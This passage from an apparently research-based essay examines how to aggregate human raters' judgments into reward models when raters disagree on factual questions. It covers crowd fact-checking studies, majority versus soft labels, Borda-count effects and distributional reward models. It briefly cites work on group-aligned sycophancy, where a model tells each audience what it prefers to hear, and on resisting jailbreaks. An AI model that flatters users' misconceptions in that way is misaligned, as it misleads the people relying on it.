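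The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. All three chose the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3% of articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62 overall and 0.56 for political articles. Other professionals also disagreed. Four journalists who rated the same articles had an average correlation of 0.67, and Allen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.66 between the ratings of two established organisations, FactCheck.org and PolitiFact. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* also points out that sometimes only one organisation examines a claim, which leaves no other verdict to compare.

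Small crowds did about as well by this standard. When participants saw the publisher's name, the average rating of eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than the 0.62 among the fact-checkers. With 22 participants, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' 0.62. When most of the fact-checkers had called one article true but not the other, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. This comparison is the study's closest equivalent to a factual preference label, although the two articles could be about different subjects.

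When Allen and colleagues used the crowd's ratings to classify articles as true or not, the crowd was right on 82.6% of the articles on which the fact-checkers had been unanimous and 74.2% of the rest. It still got about one in six of the clearer cases wrong. If those errors came from shared misconceptions, a larger crowd would not remove them, and performance did level off at around 26 people.

Their main comparison also favors the crowd. They compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers but compared the fact-checkers with one another individually, and an average contains less random error than a single rating. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, avoided this by testing every panel, lay or professional, against a single journalist outside it. They used 368 articles, including nearly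 all of Allen and colleagues' set. For each article, they collected ratings from four journalists and, under each version of the task, from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives. When lay raters simply opened the article and judged it, about eight of them predicted a journalist's rating as well as another journalist did, but even 54 did not predict it as well as the average of two journalists.

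Other results are mixed. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research and reaches the conclusion in its title, but three of its four authors had also run the 2021 study. Resnick and colleagues cite a study by William Godel and others in which crowds judged popular articles soon after publication and did worse than a journalist. Misconceptions may be harder to avoid before corrections appear, though the two studies also differed in how articles were chosen.

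These crowds produced average ratings on a scale, whereas a majority label counts votes. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* About 600 American raters judged 180 statements by American and Australian politicians, with ten raters per statement on each of three scales. Agreement among raters was close to chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 to 0.13), but their average ratings still separated broadly true statements from broadly false ones. The most common rating tended to present false statements as truer than they were, while the average did not. A few raters who are sure that a statement is false will lower the average without changing which rating is most common.

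### Political balance and raters' backgrounds

The crowds in Allen and colleagues' main comparison contained equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but the researchers also simulated crowds of 26 from a single party. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did, yet an all-Democrat crowd was not significantly better than a balanced one. Neither were crowds made up only of people with above-average political knowledge, or only of people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking. With 26 raters, the random errors of the weaker raters mostly cancelled out. But selecting the better raters roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers, which matters for preference datasets with only a few raters per pair.

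Resnick and colleagues found a larger gap. When raters searched for evidence before judging, two liberals or five to six conservatives were enough to match one journalist. This could mean the liberals were better informed, or that they shared some of the journalists' political leanings. The researchers say they cannot tell which from their data, because the journalists' ratings are the study's only measure of truth.

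Roitero and colleagues also found that background affected judgments. Raters who did better on a reflective-thinking test were somewhat better at telling true statements from false ones (a correlation of 0.15), as were older raters (0.13). Education and income made no significant difference. Liberals did better than conservatives, and opponents of a wall on the Mexican border did better than supporters, but party identification had no significant effect. The correlations are small, so choosing raters by these traits would improve a panel only slightly. Experience may also help, since Soprano's *In Crowd Veritas* (2023) reports that judgments improved over time in studies that ran for several rounds.

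Balance works well in the United States partly because the two parties are of similar size and, as Allen and colleagues suggest, their biases may cancel. They warn that elsewhere a method like theirs might let a majority certify falsehoods about a minority. Giving the groups equal numbers of raters would prevent one from winning through size alone, but it would not ensure a correct result. Balance helps only when the smaller group knows the answer, and does harm when that group holds the misconception. In the two-question example, a panel of 50 raters from each group would cast 55 of its 100 votes for the true answer on question 1 and 45 on question 2, which would correct the label on question 1 but make the label on question 2 wrong.

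### Searching for evidence before judging

Resnick and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether evidence improves judgments. They randomly assigned raters to one of three versions of the task. Some just read the article. Others also had to search the web and submit a link to the best evidence they found. A third group did not search, but reviewed up to four links from those who had, including the most popular choices among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

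| | No search | Own search | Other raters' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, for political articles from Allen and colleagues' set | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Correlation of one rater with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

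Evidence brought liberals and conservatives closer together, most of all on political articles, and brought both closer to the journalists. This would be expected if some of the original disagreement came from false beliefs that a web search could correct. The move towards the journalists is a better sign of accuracy than agreement between the two groups alone, since they could have converged on the same mistake.

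The two right-hand columns also illustrate the effect of correlated errors. Raters who reviewed the same links agreed more than those who searched for themselves, and their individual ratings were just as close to a journalist's. But 54 of them together could not match three journalists, while about 15 raters who had searched separately could. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the shared links led raters to make the same errors, which averaging could not remove. A developer who gives every rater the same source document may therefore get more agreement but a less accurate panel, unless the source is reliable enough to settle the question.

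Some of the benefit of searching may come from the raters who searched having been more careful to begin with. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned just to read, because the longer task led more people to drop out or fail the quiz on the instructions. Searching also does not guarantee agreement. Roitero and colleagues' raters also had to find a source for every judgment, and they still agreed little more than expected by chance.

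In Resnick and colleagues' study, having raters search raised the price of a rating from $0.50 to $1 but reduced the number of raters needed. Four raters who searched could match one journalist for $4 per article. MultiPref already has four raters per pair, so a panel of that size is realistic for preference data. The instructions would have to change more, since developers such as Bai and colleagues have not expected raters to do much fact-checking.

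## The arguments for and against keeping disagreement on facts

Politically balanced crowds judge most factual claims correctly, so the dispute over whether to keep their disagreement is about the claims they get wrong. Two hypothetical votes illustrate both sides.

In the dialect case, a user asks what a witness meant by "She been married", with the stress on "been". In African American English, this means she married long ago and is still married. Many other English speakers take it to mean the marriage is over. The model offers one answer for each reading, and the 30 of 100 raters who know the dialect choose the correct answer.

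Real misunderstandings of this kind are common, even among professionals. Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Testifying while black*, played everyday sentences in Black English to 27 court reporters, a third of Philadelphia's official pool. On average, the reporters paraphrased 33% of the sentences correctly. They transcribed 82.9% of the words accurately, below the 95% that certification requires. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (2026) found that human transcribers and AI both made more mistakes on Black English than on standard American English.

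In the election case, a user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election, and 70 of the 100 raters choose the answer that names Joe Biden, who won. The other 30 vote against it because they believe that Donald Trump won. The dialect case has the same 70 to 30 split, but there the minority is right.

### The argument for keeping disagreement

The argument for keeping the minority's votes has three steps:

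1. On some factual questions, a minority of raters knows more than the majority.
2. Majority voting deletes that minority's labels.
3. Majority voting therefore discards evidence about which answer is true.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, defend this reasoning. They argue that disagreement can be informative even where there is a fact of the matter, contrary to the common assumption that it is mere error there and matters only on subjective tasks, where it raises questions of fairness. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a task, so the members of a varied group are less likely to all make the same mistake. Clinical experts, for example, disagree in informative ways when they label medical data. In another example, an evaluator notices a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other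 datasets that an attacker could combine with it. If nobody else on the panel knows about those datasets, a majority vote treats her warning as an outlier.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to the word "bias". If a developer treats the average label as the truth, any rater far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. But that rater may know more than the others, in which case the average is wrong.

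**Some minorities know more.** The minority in the dialect case does, but the 30 dissenters in the election case have no special access to the vote count. The election case doesn't refute the premise, which is only about *some* minorities, but it does show that dissent alone is not a sign of knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept this and say that not all minority positions merit preservation. They expect diversity to help most on tasks that are complex or uncertain, or that require knowledge of a particular social situation. They think differences in background may matter little on routine tasks.

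Fazelpour and Fleisher also warn against using group membership as a substitute for knowledge. They draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. A standpoint is a set of concepts and skills for gathering and judging evidence, which people acquire by working together to understand and resist a form of oppression. Members of the oppressed group are more likely to acquire one, but they don't have it automatically, and outsiders can acquire it too. Adding raters from a marginalised group may therefore add no expertise, while giving the developer false confidence that the panel is well informed. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups instead of relying on demographic quotas.

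Understanding a dialect is simpler than having a standpoint, but belonging to a group doesn't guarantee either. Not all African Americans speak African American English, and some of its speakers are not African American. Jones and colleagues found no relation between court reporters' race and their accuracy, though with 27 reporters they could have missed a moderate difference. A developer would do better to test whether raters understand the dialect than to record their race.

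**Majority voting deletes the minority's labels in both cases.** But keeping the votes is not enough to protect a correct minority. If the developer trains on the 30% share in the dialect case, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the true answer a reward 0.85 lower than the false one, though the gap is smaller than it would be under majority voting. Fazelpour and Fleisher object to methods that weaken a relevant minority's influence as well as those that remove it. To reverse the result, a developer would have to give the 30 informed votes more total weight than the other 70.

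The deleted labels were evidence in the dialect case, provided that the developer knew which raters understood the dialect. Without that information, the developer would see only a 30% minority, as in the election case. The raters' labels in the election case are good evidence of what people believe but almost no evidence of who won, because official counts are much more reliable.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement is useful even to someone who can't tell which side is right, because it is a reason to be less confident. A developer who learns that 30 raters rejected the winning reading of the witness's sentence has a reason to check it. In the election case, checking would also do no harm, but training the model to express doubt about the result would make it less accurate. So a split vote is a better guide to which questions to investigate than to how confident the model should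 sound.

Many of the benefits that Fazelpour and Fleisher describe come from people exchanging reasons, which raters don't do when they work alone. In the dialect case, an informed rater could explain the grammar and change the others' minds. In the election case, the dissenters would probably cite allegations of fraud, which someone could compare with court rulings and recounts. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore suggest collecting justifications along with the labels. However, sharing arguments can also lead raters to make the same mistakes, as sharing links did in Resnick and colleagues' study.

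Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, provide experimental evidence for keeping disagreement about toxicity, but not about facts. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model answers, then trained models on the toxicity ratings, combined in five ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all also gave the model about three times as many ratings to train on, which may explain some of the gain. More importantly, what counts as toxic depends partly on a rater's values, and the study didn't measure whether the models became more accurate.

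### The argument against

The opposing argument also has three steps:

1. A factual question has one correct answer.
2. A record of who believes what is not evidence of who is right.
3. A reward that honours every group's judgment also honours its misconceptions.

It concludes that the reward should favour the same answer for everyone, however much the raters disagree.

**There is one correct answer.** Only one candidate won the election. The witness's sentence also has one correct interpretation, although the question has to specify the speaker, since the same words could mean something else in another dialect. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bases its training method on this premise, arguing that access to the truth should not depend on a user's demographic group. But it defines a universal truth as a statement "widely accepted as correct", and a sufficiently widespread misconception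 fits that definition better than the true answer does.

It is similarly difficult to recognise factual questions by how much people agree about them, because people disagree about facts too, as *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) points out. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) lists misinformation among the reasons. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) treats objectivity as a matter of degree, with little or no disagreement among raters at the objective end of the scale. By that measure, both invented questions would look fairly subjective. A developer therefore has to decide whether a question is factual from its content rather than from how raters voted.

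The claim that beliefs are not evidence of who is right is too strong if taken literally. Under the conditions of Condorcet's theorem, votes are good evidence, and most large majorities on ordinary questions are correct. But one cannot tell from votes alone which majorities are wrong.

Asking raters how confident they are may not help either. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) demonstrates this by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most people answer yes to both, but Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg. In a simplified model of these questions, everyone starts with the same background odds and receives one private clue pointing to yes or no.

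| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Starting odds of yes | 7 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Share who would vote yes if yes were true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share who would vote yes if no were true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of those voting no | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The confidence figures follow from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds of yes by how much likelier the clue is if the answer is yes than if it is no. For Philadelphia, a clue pointing to yes multiplies the odds by (20/21)/(2/3), or 10/7, which turns 7 to 5 into 2 to 1. For Columbia, it multiplies them by (2/3)/(1/6), or 4, which turns 1 to 2 into 2 to 1. The two questions produce the same votes and confidence levels but have different correct answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence levels can get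 both right, even when everyone reasons perfectly.

A developer can avoid this result by also collecting information about the people who hold the beliefs. Prelec and colleagues also asked people to predict how others would vote. Those who knew that Philadelphia was not the capital expected to be outnumbered, while those who thought it was expected almost everyone to agree with them. Across 490 questions, choosing the answer that was more popular than predicted led to 21% fewer errors than majority voting. In the dialect case, a comprehension test would serve a similar purpose.

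**Honouring every group's judgment means honouring its misconceptions too.** This is the strongest of the three premises, but it applies only to methods that let a group's votes determine the answer its members receive. In the election case, a model trained this way would tell one group that Trump won. In the dialect case, it would give the correct reading to people who know the dialect and the wrong one to everyone else, including the users who most need the explanation. The harm arises whether the mistaken group is a minority or a majority.

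Fleisig and colleagues warn that personalised models could support misinformation that a user already believes. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, observe that training a model on a group's own answers "encodes what an audience prefers to hear". Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a system that mirrors every user's view doesn't challenge any of them. Their subject is contested values, where a user's view may be as reasonable as anyone else's. The case for challenging a user is stronger when the user is mistaken about a fact.

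### Keeping votes without rewarding them

The two arguments have compatible conclusions, since one is against deleting the votes and the other is against making the reward match them. A developer could keep every vote, use the whole record to work out which answer is true, and then reward that answer for all users.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* distinguishes between weak and strong perspectivism. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, describes weak perspectivism as producing a single label, though it may weight raters unequally, and strong perspectivism as keeping the full range of labels for the model to learn. She recommends the weak form for factual tasks and the strong form for evaluative ones, such as judging tone. She warns that using the strong form on facts can mean modelling noise as if it were a perspective. A misconception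 is arguably worse than noise, because it is consistent enough for a model to learn.

The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates collecting differing judgments from deciding what a model should do with them. On factual questions, that decision depends on what purpose the developer thinks the raters' votes serve.

### What role raters play

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can exercise authority, which means that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not the decision is correct. Each role calls for a different way of choosing raters and combining their votes.

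| Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to decide as the designers would | Usually as noise, so a single winner is enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | A single winner is usually enough, and vote shares can mislead |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the vote shares, because they are what the developer wants to measure |
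| Authority | A random, representative sample | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as one starting point |

Developers have treated raters in more than one of these ways. Coyne classifies InstructGPT under extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. This approach fits the evidence role better.

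How to treat the dialect case depends on the raters' role. If they are extending the designers' judgment, a designer who understands the dialect can overrule the 70. If they are providing evidence about a fact, the developer should give most weight to those who understand the dialect. If the developer wants to know how the public interprets the sentence, the 70–30 split is the answer.

In his table, Coyne recommends a single winner when ratings serve as evidence about facts, which he considers defensible on Condorcet's reasoning. That reasoning fails when most raters share a misconception. Using ratings as evidence is therefore a stronger reason to weight raters by their knowledge than to count their votes equally.

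Representativeness matters most for a group's authority to make decisions. When reasonable people disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, someone still has to decide how the model will behave. Coyne argues that a randomly chosen, representative group can have some right to decide, because it stands in for the people affected. Its members don't need to be experts, and those who are outvoted can accept the result as fair without thinking it correct.

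This justification does not apply to facts. Whether a dose of medicine is safe does not depend on how fairly the panel was chosen. A representative panel roughly reproduces the population's beliefs, including its misconceptions, so when most people are wrong, perfect sampling could make the false answer more certain to win. When raters supply evidence about an objective matter such as harm, Coyne considers a wide range of relevant experience more important than matching the population's proportions. On that view, a developer might recruit many speakers of a dialect for questions about it, even if they are a small share of the public.

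Juries are ordinary citizens with the authority to decide questions of fact, but that authority can make a verdict binding without making it true. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's view that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because jurors are selected at random. Authority and evidence can therefore work together, although raters, unlike juries, seldom hear evidence from both sides before they decide.

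### Splitting the task by dimension

Coyne recommends dividing rating into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and method of aggregation, because no single role suits every kind of judgment. He notes that even helpfulness combines correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Designers could decide on tone, informed raters could judge accuracy, and a representative panel could decide political questions that have no agreed answer. In the earlier example of a city's tap water, knowledgeable raters would assess the lead level and the medical evidence, and a representative panel would decide how much risk is acceptable.

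The election case is harder to divide. Coyne accepts that there is an objective fact about who won in 2020, but he assigns the question of whether a model should take a stance on it to authority, because a decision to answer or refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A representative panel could then decide whether the model discusses the result, but not what the result was. However, if many panel members vote for refusal because they believe that Trump won, their false belief will keep the true answer from users without appearing in the model's output.

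Splitting the task also requires the developer to decide how much each dimension counts. Coyne acknowledges this, but points out that a single combined preference already involves a hidden weighting. With separate scores, the developer at least has to choose the weights openly. If accuracy gets too little weight, a false answer with a pleasant tone can still earn the higher reward.

### Conditions on which the dispute turns

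Keeping disagreement can improve accuracy only if someone can identify the informed raters without having the answer to every question. In the dialect case, a comprehension test would be enough to identify them. In a general dataset, the most practical clue may be how raters did on other questions, but this works only if their reliability carries over from one question to another. In the two-question example, a developer who trusted group B because of question 1 would be misled on question 2.

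A developer can use groups rather than individual records only if knowledge correlates with the group labels in the data. Fleisig and colleagues report that race, social media use and opinions about toxic content helped to predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education did not. Factual knowledge may be at least as hard to predict from demographics.

If a method combines the groups' votes into one reward score, knowledge from one group can correct an error in another. A method that scores each group separately can leave the model giving the mistaken group the wrong answer, even when it gives everyone else the right one.

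Finally, the accuracy votes have to reflect what raters think is true. Asking "Which answer is correct?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" should help, but a rater may still choose the answer that supports their party or sounds more polite.

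## Reward models that predict the spread of judgments

A developer who knows how raters voted, but not who cast which vote, can still preserve the disagreement. The developer can train the reward model on vote shares, train it to predict a range of rewards for each answer, or train several reward functions that rank answers differently from one another as often as the raters did. Without rater identities, these methods can't give extra weight to the raters who know the answer, but they can weaken the effect of a majority that is wrong or show which questions need checking.

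### Training on soft labels

With soft labels, the reward gap is the log odds of the vote. On question 1 of the two-question example, the true answer scores 0.20 lower than the false one (ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20), and on question 2 it scores 0.20 higher. Majority labels would rank the answers in the same order, but with a larger gap.

Reinforcement learning can widen that gap again. With a weight τ of 0.1 on the drift penalty, the odds of the false answer on question 1 grow by a factor of e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that started with even odds on both questions would then give the false answer to question 1 and the true answer to question 2, each 88% of the time. Soft labels weaken the influence of the false majority, but they also weaken that of the correct majority by the same amount.

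A developer can also train on one randomly drawn vote per pair, drawing again on each pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that, on average, this has the same objective as training on soft labels, although individual updates are noisier where raters disagree more.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that soft labels have improved prediction in several settings. The results for reward models are mixed. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with three billion parameters on the MultiPref dataset. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the soft-label model chose the better answer 71.7% of the time and the majority-label model 75.9%. On PPE-Preference, which tests agreement with human choices, the soft-label model did better, scoring 59.3% to the majority-label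 model's 57.1%. When the researchers trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3, soft labels did better on both tests.

Small panels make soft labels noisy. If 45% of a large population would choose the true answer, four randomly chosen raters will favour it 24% of the time, split evenly 37% of the time and favour the false answer 39% of the time.

### Why preference learning amounts to a Borda count

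When raters compare more than two answers to a prompt, the reward model has to combine several vote shares into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote against the other answers.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, at the optimum, an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. Each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate, since otherwise a small change in its reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate also rises with the reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every answer any score, conditions that real reward models only approximate.

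Suppose 100 raters rank three answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Of these raters, 55 know it is Canberra, and rank Sydney second and Melbourne third. The other 45 believe it is Sydney, and rank Melbourne second and Canberra third.

| Answer | Share against Canberra | Share against Sydney | Share against Melbourne | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
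| Sydney | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Melbourne | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers Canberra in both of its comparisons, but Sydney has the highest Borda score because nobody ranks it last. Solving the Bradley-Terry equations gives Sydney a reward about 0.53 above Canberra's. If the developer had first converted each comparison to a majority label, the model would have ranked answers by how many comparisons they won (the Copeland rule), and Canberra would have come first. So keeping the vote shares can put a false answer above the true one when majority labels would not. It can also correct a majority's mistake, because if Canberra and Sydney swapped places in every rater's ranking, Canberra would come first even though most raters preferred Sydney.

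The order of two answers can also depend on which others the developer includes. Without Melbourne, Canberra would win under either kind of label. Halpern and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which adding near-duplicates of an answer can change the rewards of other answers. Near-duplicates are common because language models phrase the same answer in many ways. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but it depends on how the developer measures resemblance. Two answers that differ only in a date may look like duplicates even though one is false.

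Some sets of vote shares do not fit any single reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3 and answer 3 beats answer 1, each with two thirds of the vote. Each win requires a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69, so the three gaps would add up to 2.08. But if each answer has one fixed reward, the gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, so the model's prediction must be wrong for at least one vote share. Dong and colleagues tested their theory on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, so their results do not show how often such cycles occur on factual questions.

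### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, because most of its users are wealthy and prefer other content. On a factual question, the hidden context includes what each rater knows.

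Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of rewards to represent how its value changes with the hidden context. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for a bell curve. The probability that raters prefer answer 1 is then

P(answer 1 preferred) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the means differ by 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will prefer the answer with the higher mean. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. It can therefore explain a close vote by a wide spread, whereas a Bradley-Terry model has to shrink the gap.

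The second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward levels. To predict a vote, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which answer 1 has the higher level, plus half the probability of a tie. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can have two peaks, one for each side of a dispute.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The model received no labels showing which criterion applied. The researchers measured the share of variation in reward that came from the answers themselves and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but it fell to 0.53 for the combined data, which showed that the model had detected the mixture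 of criteria.

However, comparisons alone do not always determine the spread. An even vote can come from indifferent raters, such as those who are guessing, or from two groups with firm, opposing views. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater is not enough to distinguish these cases, but two per rater are enough under mild conditions.

Fang and colleagues prove a related result for the bell-curve model. Doubling every mean and standard deviation, or adding a constant to every mean, changes neither the predicted votes nor the order of the answers. But a single pair of answers provides only one vote share from which to estimate two means and two standard deviations, so the model has to infer the rest using patterns in other prompts.

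They solve this by collecting two more labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose an answer's quality has an 84% chance of exceeding a low threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding a high threshold of 1. The mean is then 1, because the chance of exceeding 1 is 50%. An 84% chance of exceeding 0 means that 0 is one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is also 1.

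Fang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Trained on MultiPref, the bell-curve model scored 73.2% on RewardBench without the extra labels and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. The extra labels came from another reward model or from AI judges and may reflect information that the raters lacked, so the improvement could come from that information as much as from a better estimate of the spread. On PPE-Preference, however, one version that used an AI judge scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% for ordinary soft labels.

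*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the categorical version. The researchers had a language model rate each answer from 1 to 9 and used its probabilities for the nine digits as the distribution. They trained it on 130,000 comparisons, mainly from the public datasets Skywork Reward Preference and UltraFeedback. Each comparison had one chosen and one rejected answer, so the predicted spread did not come from counted votes. Here too, extra information about quality improved accuracy. Adding labels that marked answers as good, normal or bad raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PPE Correctness, which uses tasks with checkable answers, from 66.1% to 67.3%.

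*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. Its model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a reward for the answer, using the same technique as many image generators. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible rewards, which can form any number of clusters.

They compared these samples with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, which include a correctness score from 0 to 4. Raters' correctness scores differed by at least two points on 42% of answers. The model's samples formed separate clusters for 62.0% of answers that received both high and low scores, but also for 37.6% of answers on which raters were within a point of one another. The predicted spread is therefore somewhat informative about disagreement over correctness, but it produces many false alarms. On two of three measures of distance from the human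 scores, the model did slightly worse than a single fixed distribution used for every answer.

### Matching vote shares with several reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward function with several weighted ones, each of which gives every answer a fixed score. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher matches the share of raters who chose that answer. The researchers measure the error as the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

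To train the set, they fit the first function to the vote shares, then fit a second to the first one's errors. After each addition, they adjust all the weights and repeat. They tested this on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. The votes came from people, except in PersonalLLM, where they came from AI scorers. In many cases, two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single function could if it had to assign all of a comparison's votes to one side. This is a weak baseline, because a single Bradley-Terry model can express a 55% preference as a small reward gap.

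The functions do not necessarily correspond to real groups of raters. Many different sets can produce the same vote shares, as the two-question example shows:

| How a function votes | Weight in set 1 | Weight in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True on both questions | 0% | 45% |
| True on question 1 only | 45% | 0% |
| True on question 2 only | 55% | 10% |
| False on both questions | 0% | 45% |
| **Total for the true answer, question 1** | **45%** | **45%** |
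| **Total for the true answer, question 2** | **55%** | **55%** |

Only set 2 contains a function that is right on both questions. A developer who has only the vote shares cannot tell which set is closer to the raters' actual beliefs or which function to trust.

The researchers suggest training a separate language model for each function. A system could show the user several models' answers, choose the model that best fits the user, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight. On question 1, random choice would produce the false answer 55% of the time. Showing both answers would reveal the dispute, but the user would still need another way to find out which was true.

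The researchers also prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the raters without losing much calibration. This protects against extreme views, but because it removes functions based on their distance from the raters' opinions, it could remove the most accurate function if the dataset contains mostly common misconceptions.

### Risk-averse scoring on factual questions

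A developer whose reward model predicts a full distribution of rewards can score an answer by a low quantile, such as the reward it exceeds 90% of the time, instead of the mean. This favours answers that few raters strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Their categorical model preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of jailbreak prompts when it scored answers by the mean, and on 13.4% when it used the low quantile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time.

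To apply the same rule to the two-question example, suppose the developer has recovered each group's rewards. On question 1, the true answer's reward minus the other answer's is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 in group A and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in group B. These are only differences, so the developer also has to choose a zero point. One natural choice is to centre each group's rewards so that the two answers' rewards sum to zero.

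| | Group A (70% of raters) | Group B (30%) | Mean | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, true answer | −0.42 | 0.69 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Question 1, false answer | 0.42 | −0.69 | 0.09 | −0.69 |
| Question 2, true answer | 0.42 | −0.69 | 0.09 | −0.69 |
| Question 2, false answer | −0.42 | 0.69 | −0.09 | −0.42 |

Selecting by the low quantile gives the true answer on question 1 and the false answer on question 2. Group B is more one-sided than group A on both questions, so its objections produce the lowest rewards and the rule selects the answer group B prefers each time.

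A rule that also penalises disagreement, but measures it by the standard deviation, gives the opposite results. All four answers have a standard deviation of 0.51, so subtracting any multiple of it lowers every score equally and leaves their order unchanged. The rule therefore picks the answer with the higher mean, which is the false answer on question 1 and the true answer on question 2.

The result also depends on which answer's reward the developer sets to zero. If it is the false answer's reward for both groups, all the disagreement is attached to the true answer, and the low quantile picks the false answer on both questions. Setting the true answer's reward to zero instead makes the rule pick the true answer both times. The votes are the same in each case, so the developer would need to know already which answer is true to choose the zero point that works.

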